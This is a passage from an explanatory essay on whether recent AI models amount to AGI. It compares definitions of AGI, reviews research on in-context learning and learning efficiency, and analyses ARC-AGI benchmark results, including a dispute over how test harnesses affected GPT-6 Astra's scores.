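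On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) points out that he had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. That interest doesn't make him wrong, but nobody can check his claim or Brockman's because, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes, neither specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Within hours Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

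Marcus's test comes from a bet he made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2027. They include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

Forrester, a research and consulting company, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. The scoring supports this objection. Three of the ten tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel. A system that completed only the other seven would fail, so it would have to meet at least one of these prize-winning standards to pass. Nearly every person would fail, though Marcus could answer that a system with an LLM's vast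 knowledge should face a higher standard than one person does.

The test results released with Astra didn't settle the matter either. Astra did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, but the benchmark's makers cautioned against reading that as proof of AGI. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, but AGI Society notes that a different, unreleased model produced it. A company with one model that does original mathematics and another that operates a computer well doesn't necessarily have a single system that does both.

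Ethan Mollick made a more careful claim in November, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, which excludes physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. He gives this definition first, so readers can judge his conclusion against it. After trying Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks as different as reprogramming a small keyboard and planning a business, he concludes that it is "almost" AGI. By "jagged" he means that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

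### Whether to give up the term

In 2025, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues went further and urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. Their main objection is that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want quite different things. A vague goal also encourages bad science, since almost any improvement can pass for progress towards it and no result counts against it.

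Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that someone has to choose which abilities count as general, and that the word makes this choice about values look purely technical. They also say researchers may put off hard decisions about what a system is for because they assume a general one will cope with anything. They would prefer specific and varied goals, and more say for the people the technology affects.

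One reply is that a vague goal can still guide good research. Doctors don't agree on an exact definition of health, yet medicine has made progress because researchers break the goal into things they can measure, such as survival after a heart attack. Hendrycks and colleagues did the same with AGI. They gave a score of zero for memory storage, a specific weakness that researchers can work on, and a later model's score could show that this work had failed.

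This reply is a better defence of the research than of the term "AGI". With ten separate scores, a researcher can try to raise one without having a view on whether the total counts as AGI. The term is still useful for asking whether one system can have all the abilities together, which no single test addresses.

### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

The table applies the main definitions to GPT-6 Astra, since Brockman and Huang were talking about that model. "Undecidable" means the public evidence, or the definition, doesn't allow a verdict.

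| Definition | Must it learn new skills? | GPT-6 Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter; 2019 contract | No | Not met | It can't do most physical work, and it fails many office tasks |
| Reported 2023 contract | No | Undecidable | The test was future profit, under documents that are not public |
| *Levels of AGI*, Emerging | Yes, by any method | Met | Google DeepMind's team already put the weaker ChatGPT of 2023 here |
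| *Levels of AGI*, Competent | Yes, by any method | Undecidable | There is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare it with skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, and retain what it learns | Not met | Its weights stay fixed in use, and saved notes are a workaround |
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, in effect | Undecidable | Nobody can compute the score, and there is no pass mark |
| Wang | Yes | Undecidable | The answer depends on whether using notes counts as adapting |
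| Bennett | Yes | Undecidable | It has helped with new mathematics, but nobody has shown that it can run its own research |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Only from the prompt | Met | It has all the breadth of the 2023 models and more |
| Marcus and Brundage | Optional (one task in ten) | Undecidable | Benchmark scores can't show whether a book deserves a Pulitzer |
| Mollick | No | Not met | He found the newer Fable 5.2 only "almost" there |

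OpenAI has most reason to contest the verdict on the Charter's definition. It reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step office workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which Business Standard describes as a benchmark of realistic office tasks. Neither figure comes with a human score, so they don't directly show that people do better. But even Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests. That result and the exclusion of physical jobs make it hard to argue that these models meet the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work". The case would be closer if OpenAI meant only work at a computer.

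The sceptic's argument assumes, without saying so, that AGI must be able to learn as people do. The definitions of Wang, Bennett, and Hendrycks and colleagues require this, but the Charter, the profit test and Mollick's definition do not. A sceptic who uses one of those last three has to show that the work itself can't be done without such learning. That may be true of many jobs, because employers change their procedures and every customer is different, but it needs its own evidence.

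People who agree that AGI must learn can still disagree about what counts as learning. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman agreed that a real AI should learn from its users and adapt to them, but he called it a detail whether the memory is in the weights or in a scratchpad of notes. Astra already relies partly on notes. When it writes software in OpenAI's Codex, it can keep notes that carry over when one context window fills up and a new one starts.

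A chatbot might save the firm's rule about quoting prices "net" as a note and follow it a week later. By Brockman's standard, it has then learned the rule. Hendrycks and colleagues would say it has looked the rule up, as a person with amnesia might. They gave GPT-5 a zero for memory storage although ChatGPT could already save such notes.

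## What it means to learn a new skill from scratch

People mean several things when they say that LLMs cannot learn new skills from scratch. A note about prices tests only one of them, whether a model keeps what a user has told it. An unfamiliar board game can show the differences. A model may need ten thousand games to get as good as a teenager gets in ten, which is a problem of sample efficiency (how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill). It may cope with any game that resembles chess or poker but fail at this one however long it plays, because nothing in its training resembles it. It may play well after someone explains the rules but never work them out by trying moves. Or it may learn the game in an afternoon and forget it by the next day.

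A learner can have any of these weaknesses without the others. A slow student may never forget what she has learned, while Henry Molaison could follow a new instruction but would forget it within minutes. So when a chatbot applies a new price rule after reading one sentence, this shows that some learning takes very few examples, but not that the model could discover the rule by itself.

The phrase "from scratch" is also a problem because it suggests a learner that starts with nothing. A fair comparison of two learners must account for what each already knew.

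### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to judging intelligence by skill alone, because a developer can produce skill by building in the answers or supplying almost unlimited practice. The resulting program may beat every human at chess and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for.

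For one task and one course of training, the core of his measure is

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Skill is the learner's score on the task, and the formula applies once that score reaches a chosen level. The three quantities are fractions of the information in a solution. Chollet defines this information using the length of the shortest computer program that reaches the chosen level.

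Priors are the part of the solution that the learner has before it starts to practise. Their size is how much shorter the solution program becomes when it can use what the learner already contains. Experience is the relevant new information that practice supplies. Repeating the same situation adds no experience, and neither does irrelevant information, so years of listening to music do not count as experience for someone learning to drive.

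Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that practice does not provide. It is measured by finding the shortest program that does as well as possible in the practice situations, then working out how much more that program would need to pass the test. If it needs nothing more, the difficulty and the efficiency are both zero, because a learner could have passed just by fitting the practice situations.

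Suppose two learners become equally good at a new card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first started with 0.1 of the solution and got 0.2 from practice, so its efficiency is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second is a program whose developer built in 0.7 of the solution. It got another 0.1 from practice, so its efficiency is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, even though it practised less.

The full measure averages over the courses of training a learner might receive, gives more weight to more valuable skills, and then averages over a chosen range of tasks, called the scope, so a score applies only to the scope chosen. Chollet is mainly interested in the range of tasks that people can learn.

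As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate these scores exactly, but the definition helps in designing tests. A fair test should use tasks that are new to both the learner and its developer, and should assume only knowledge that all the test-takers share. For comparisons between machines and people, Chollet suggests assuming only what humans seem to know from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that some things act to achieve goals, along with the basics of number and geometry.

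*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. An employer may not care about this kind of efficiency at all. If a new accountant learns the firm's software in a morning because she has used four similar programs, Chollet's measure gives her less credit for learning it quickly, but her employer is glad she can start work so soon.

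The relevant part of an LLM's pretraining also belongs in the denominator, whether one classes it as prior knowledge or as experience, so learning a price rule from one sentence does not by itself make a model an efficient learner. But a person's upbringing belongs in the denominator too.

### What players bring to an unfamiliar game

People often master a simple video game within minutes, without instructions. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much of that speed comes from what players already know. In their game, a figure has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy. The researchers told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them the goal. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, while keeping its structure and shortest route the same. A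 different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures (a ladder looks like fire, an enemy like a coin) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
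| As with empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoys surround the plain blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Hiding all the visual cues made players eleven times slower. The true effect is probably larger, since many people gave up on that version and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others going. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

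These results also suggest that people rely on visual cues when they explore without instructions. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door because the pictures made the goal obvious. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. With all the cues hidden, players moved almost at random.

Familiar pictures explain only part of the human advantage. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, needed about 4 million in both cases. Using unfamiliar pictures therefore cut the players' advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow means left, and that games have goals. The remaining advantage could come from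 that knowledge or from a better way of learning, and the experiment can't separate the two. The agent also dates from 2018 and was not a language model.

Even that agent started with a bias, because the design of its network favours the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. When the researchers made this assumption useless, the agent needed nearly twice as many moves.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues drew a princess and hid rewards elsewhere on the screen. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal, went straight to her and ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

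### A child's words and a driver's 50 hours

Language models need far more text than people do. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that an English-speaking child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its main model of 2020, on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words, more than 2,000 times as many. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on over 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times a child's total.

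The comparison between child and model is imperfect. A child also sees, touches and asks questions, and is born with a brain that evolution has shaped. The model learns dozens of languages and a good deal of law, chemistry and programming, while the child learns one or two languages and how to get along with people. But a gap remains despite these differences. A child who has heard 100 million words can hold a sensible conversation, while a network that starts with random weights generally learns much less from the same number.

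Sceptics often make the same point with driving. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* says Florida required its writer to complete 50 supervised hours for a driving licence. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo has driven about 130,000 times as far.

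That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the two counts begin at different points. The learner's count starts with her first lesson. By then, a 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 80,000 hours, during which she has judged distances, watched people cross roads and ridden in cars. Waymo's count includes every mile since the system was new, including those after it could already drive, so it overstates how many miles the system needed to learn.

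Chollet gives a better example of inefficient learning, citing research in which 30 million driving situations were not enough to train a network to drive by simply imitating examples. That result predates 2020, and neither it nor Waymo's record concerns language models. Transformer adds that an LLM cannot drive despite all it has absorbed about cars. This is a fair point about hands-on experience, but a person who had read every book on driving and never driven could not do it either.

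An LLM can therefore look like a very slow learner or a very fast one, depending on when we start counting the text it needs. Starting from random weights, it needs thousands of times more text than a child, but once trained, it may need only a single sentence to do a new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, makes the same distinction. It describes the model as a step towards human efficiency on a new task, but as inefficient during pretraining.

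### Learning from examples in the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead kept GPT-3's weights fixed and put the task into the context window. They compared three conditions: an instruction with no examples (zero-shot), an instruction with one example (one-shot), and as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot).

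The network processes such examples like any other text. It turns each token into a long list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares a token's numbers with those of earlier tokens and adds in information from the ones that match best. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position determine the probability of each possible next token. The examples affect only these temporary numbers, called activations.

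On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The examples probably helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give, which let it use knowledge from pretraining. They are very unlikely to have taught it the answers, because knowing who painted a picture doesn't reveal the capital of a country.

That explanation doesn't fit every task. GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition, and the word can't have been in its training text. Brown and colleagues placed tasks on a spectrum from those the model recognises to those it learns anew, with translation near the first end and nonsense words near the second. They left open where most tasks lie, and said it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either.

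### Recognising a task and learning one

Examples with wrong labels can test whether a model learns a task from its examples or only recognises a task it already knows. Wrong labels should ruin its performance if it is learning the task, but matter little if it only recognises it. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that correct labels made surprisingly little difference.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) extended this to larger models, up to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3, and to 16 sets of texts to be sorted into categories. For film reviews, the standard prompt labels each review correctly as positive or negative. The second version labels them at random, so the model can still recognise that the task is to judge reviews but can't learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of review. The third version leaves out the description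 of the task and replaces the words with numbers such as 0 and 1. The researchers picked at random, for each prompt, which number meant "positive", so the model has to work this out from the examples.

With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 percentage points above chance after eight examples. Larger models and more examples brought little further improvement. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly no matter how many examples they got, but large ones improved steadily with more examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-weight model from Meta did about as well as they did with ordinary, correct labels.

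So the claim that LLMs only recognise tasks fits the small models in this study but not the large ones. But the large models learned only a modest amount, because they already had a concept of favourable and unfavourable reviews from pretraining. Once a model has identified this as the relevant difference, there are only two ways to pair the labels with the two kinds of review, and one clear example is enough to choose between them. On harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, accuracy with arbitrary numbers rose more slowly. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps new patterns back to familiar concepts.

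The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed both during pretraining and found that they competed. Models in which they competed more strongly did worse at in-context learning overall. The researchers also combined two small models to make use of both abilities, and the combination outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

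### Choosing among candidate rules

Bayesian inference precisely describes recognition. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible explanation and shifts its belief towards the explanations that best predicted the evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that pretraining makes a language model behave this way. Inferring what kind of document it has been given helps the model predict the next words. A short biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the model infers the same pattern and continues with "Polish".

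With a finite set of hidden concepts $c$, the prediction is

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Each concept makes its own prediction, and the prompt determines how much weight that prediction gets. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the right concept's prediction gets all the weight, provided that the concept differs enough from the others. Their proof also requires the right concept to be in the set.

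A small calculation shows why so few examples can be enough, and what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 possible rules for turning one list of numbers into another, such as "reverse the list" or "double the last number". One rule is right, and each example happens to fit a quarter of the wrong ones. After $n$ examples, the expected number of wrong rules left is

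$$1023 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^n$$

| Examples | Wrong rules left, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 256 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.06 |

After five examples, about one wrong rule remains alongside the right one. After seven, there is about a 94% chance that no wrong rules remain, if the examples rule them out independently. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2023) derives a similar pattern for language models, in which an upper limit on the error shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

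The learner is fast because it starts with a short list of candidate rules. A learner that started with about a trillion candidates ($2^{40}$) would need 20 examples instead of five to get down to about one wrong rule. Both learners eliminate wrong rules at the same rate, but someone who watched only the last stage would call the first one more efficient. Its advantage comes entirely from whatever shortened the list beforehand, such as evolution, schooling or pretraining.

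The learner cannot find a rule that is not on its list. If the true rule is missing, all 1,024 candidates are wrong, but on average one of them will still fit the first five examples. The learner would then apply that rule with some confidence and fail on a later case. More examples would eventually eliminate every candidate but would not produce the missing rule.

Xie and colleagues saw this kind of failure in practice with small networks trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five hidden concepts. The networks became more accurate when prompts contained more examples or longer ones, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts that were not in the training text.

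That result does not show that a frontier model would fail in the same way. Five concepts are very few, and new rules can come from combining old ones. If the learner could apply any two of its 1,024 rules in sequence, it would have about a million candidates, and ten examples would rule out all but about one of the wrong ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that models might learn some unseen concepts by combining familiar content with general operations such as copying or reordering. An unfamiliar task may therefore be a new combination of familiar parts, or it may need a part the learner doesn't have. Only tasks of the second kind are impossible in principle for a learner like this.

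Real language models also fit the Bayesian account imperfectly. A learner that simply eliminates rules would give the same answer whatever the order of the examples, but reordering them changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' networks by 10 to 40 percentage points. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes later versions of the theory that relax its assumptions. However, *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that LLMs break a condition of Bayesian learning: when the order of the data carries no information, a learner's next prediction should, on average, equal its present one. If the learner could expect the next observation to raise its estimate, it should have raised it already.

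### Attention heads that copy patterns

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes but not how the network computes it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studies one known mechanism, the induction head. Each layer has many attention heads, which are units that select information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely.

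For the price rule, suppose the conversation contains "100 euros net" and the model has just produced "250 euros". In an earlier layer, another head has added information about the preceding token to each token's numbers, so the numbers for "net" include information about "euros". The induction head matches the current "euros" with that information, gives most of its attention to "net", and raises the probability that "net" comes next. This works even for words that never occurred together in training, because the head finds the match in the current text instead of relying on a stored phrase.

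Olsson and colleagues argued that such heads contribute greatly to in-context learning generally, including in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by switching them off in models that had to predict artificial sequences of tokens from patterns in the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, picked at random, made little or no difference. A 3-billion-weight model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to do part of the task.

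Training can produce these heads without anyone designing them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, during training, the weights of a simplified two-layer network stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weights. In the paper's experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadrupled the time.

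Copying explains how a model can continue a pattern it has just seen, but not how it could fit a formula to numbers and apply it to a new input.

### An internal step of gradient descent

Training changes a network's weights by gradient descent, a series of small steps that reduce its errors. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a layer of attention can have the same effect on its predictions as gradient descent while its weights stay fixed.

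Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the task is to find a multiplier $w$ so that $y = wx$. A learner that starts at $w = 0$ and takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the average squared error over $N$ pairs arrives at

$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$$

Its prediction for a new input is then

$$\hat{y} = w\,x_{\text{new}} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x_{\text{new}})$$

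The prediction is a weighted sum of the earlier answers, and each weight comes from comparing an earlier input with the new one. A simple form of attention computes exactly this kind of sum. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.4 and a new input of 3, the prediction is (0.4/2) × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct for the rule "double it". That step size suits this example, but training a network finds one that works well on average over many tasks.

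Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training would lead to this solution. They trained a single attention layer on problems with ten input numbers and ten examples each, drawing a new rule at random for each problem. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, including on inputs of a different size from those in training. Networks with several layers learned a method that improved on plain gradient descent.

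These were small networks with a simplified form of attention, trained only on such problems. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and suggest that induction heads may be a special case of the same process. Still, each rule was new and the layer approximated it well, which is evidence against the idea that a network with fixed weights can only recognise tasks it has already met.

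But every rule was a weighted sum of the inputs. The layer could find any of infinitely many such rules, but it could not have found one that depended on, say, the largest of the ten numbers. Adding other standard parts of a transformer let the networks fit some curved relationships too, because those parts first converted the inputs into features whose weighted sum could fit the relationship. The networks had learned these features in training, so training also determined which new rules they could learn from a prompt.

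## Whether current models can learn unfamiliar tasks

Von Oswald and colleagues' networks learned new rules from a prompt, but only rules of the kind their training had prepared them for. To test whether frontier models have the same limit, researchers need tasks that are new to the models. The best-known collection is Chollet's ARC-AGI, a series of three benchmarks. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the tests.

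### Puzzles with a hidden rule

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 original, consists of small coloured grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. A grid has at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and two to six pairs of grids typically show a hidden rule at work. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to produce the matching output. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. In the following invented puzzle, 0 is an empty cell, 1 is blue and 2 is red. The first pair is

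$$
\begin{matrix}2&2&0&0\\2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{matrix}
\quad\longrightarrow\quad
\begin{matrix}2&2&0&0\\2&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{matrix}
$$

The rule could be "delete blue", "keep the shape in the top left corner" or "keep the largest shape". The second pair is

$$
\begin{matrix}2&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\end{matrix}
\quad\longrightarrow\quad
\begin{matrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\end{matrix}
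$$

Blue stays and the top left corner empties, so the first two rules are wrong. "Delete single cells" still fits both pairs. If a two-cell shape disappears in a third pair and a five-cell shape remains, that rule fails too, which leaves "keep the largest shape". The test grid might contain a green shape and a yellow one. Neither colour appeared in the examples, so the solver has to apply the idea of size to new colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

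*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept this format but made the rules harder. Many of these rules take several steps, each applied to the result of the one before, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks. A solver might have to keep only the largest shape, rotate it 90 degrees clockwise, and then recolour it based on how many holes it has.

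### From 1% to 96%

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved nearly 76% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with limited computation and passed the human baseline of 85% with much more, the newsletter Data Phoenix reported. Scores then fell back almost to zero on ARC-AGI-2. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* gives 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.0% for Claude 3.7 in March 2025.

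People found ARC-AGI-2 much easier, though not trivial. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and TechCrunch reported that panels of people got about 60% right on average.

By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% of the puzzles at $2.20 each, according to ARC Prize. A system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro solved 54%, but at $30 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, shows that the rest of the gap closed quickly.

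| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The leading models score so close to the maximum on both benchmarks that there is little room left to tell them apart. Ten models in the list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, perhaps because the same few puzzles are ambiguous or have faulty answers.

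On these puzzles, models learn unfamiliar tasks from a handful of examples, which the sceptic says they can't do. But someone has chosen the examples and arranged them to reveal the rule. Outside a test, a learner often has to find its own examples.

### Games without instructions

A familiar game can't show whether a model learns while it plays. Claude got stuck in one city in Pokémon for three days, but even a win would have been hard to interpret, because its training data included material about Pokémon. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, made this point in a 2025 talk that AI Engineer summarised.

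ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses new games, which human designers made by hand. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* introduced them in March 2026. At each turn the player sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible inputs, such as four directions, a click on a cell, or undo. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the inputs do or what completes a level.

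A player might press each direction once and see a blue block move. If the block touches a red one and returns to its starting point, red is probably dangerous. If a door opens after the block crosses a yellow cell, yellow cells may be worth visiting. The next level keeps these rules, so a player who understood the first level has an advantage over one who finished it by luck. It also adds something new, such as a second block that moves in the opposite direction.

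*Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its own tests, and 55 private games for a competition. The semi-private games are not fully private because ARC Prize has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's model.

### Scoring against human players

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by how many actions it needs compared with people. If people need $h$ actions on a level and the model needs $a$, the level's score is

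$$s = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper behind the benchmark, gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and a model 100, for which the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting more. *VISTA* (2026) adds that the total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very fast play on easy levels can't make up for failure on hard ones.

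Suppose a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A model matches the human action count on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third. Its score is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 0%) / 6 = 25%.

The human action counts come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Players who failed a level don't affect its baseline, so on hard levels the model is compared with people who were better than average. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to people collectively, and doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all.

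### The first eight months

Claude Opus 4.6, the best frontier model at the release in March 2026, scored 0.50%. The formula squares the ratio, so a model that finished every level but took 14 times as many actions as people would also score 0.5%. The score therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 completed one level in 200.

GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness. A model could get that score either by finishing everything with 26% more actions than people use, or by finishing only part of it about as efficiently as people do.

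Astra also scored 99.9% that month on a different harness, and the top scores have stayed near 100% since. ARC Prize lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for GPT-6.2 in November. The list has one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its score for GPT-6 is 99.95%, close to Astra's result on the second harness and far from 62.7%, so the October and November scores are probably not comparable with the 62.7% either.

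Other developers' models are far behind. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from prepared examples and finding one by exploration therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, unless a less suitable harness lowered these models' scores.

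### One model with two scores

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the official harness hid what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. OpenAI enabled one setting that kept the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and another, which it calls compaction, that condensed the conversation when it grew too long. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved a level beyond the first.

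ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It supplies everything needed to solve the game, but the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these are retained reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and compaction.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
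|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's weights were the same in every run. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since the lowest score with the Adapter was 34 points above the highest score without it. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little reasoning to retain, yet Astra got 96.7% with the Adapter. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping a fuller record of earlier moves. The Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

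Under the Standard harness, a model is like someone who has to leave the room after each move and continue from a note. ARC Prize's human players remembered what they had tried, so the Adapter is the fairer comparison with people in this respect. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all companies' models alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

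The 62.7% score measures how well Astra explores and takes notes under the same conditions as its rivals, while the 99.9% score measures what it can do with its developer's memory features. Many news outlets compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage did the same. On a like-for-like basis, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

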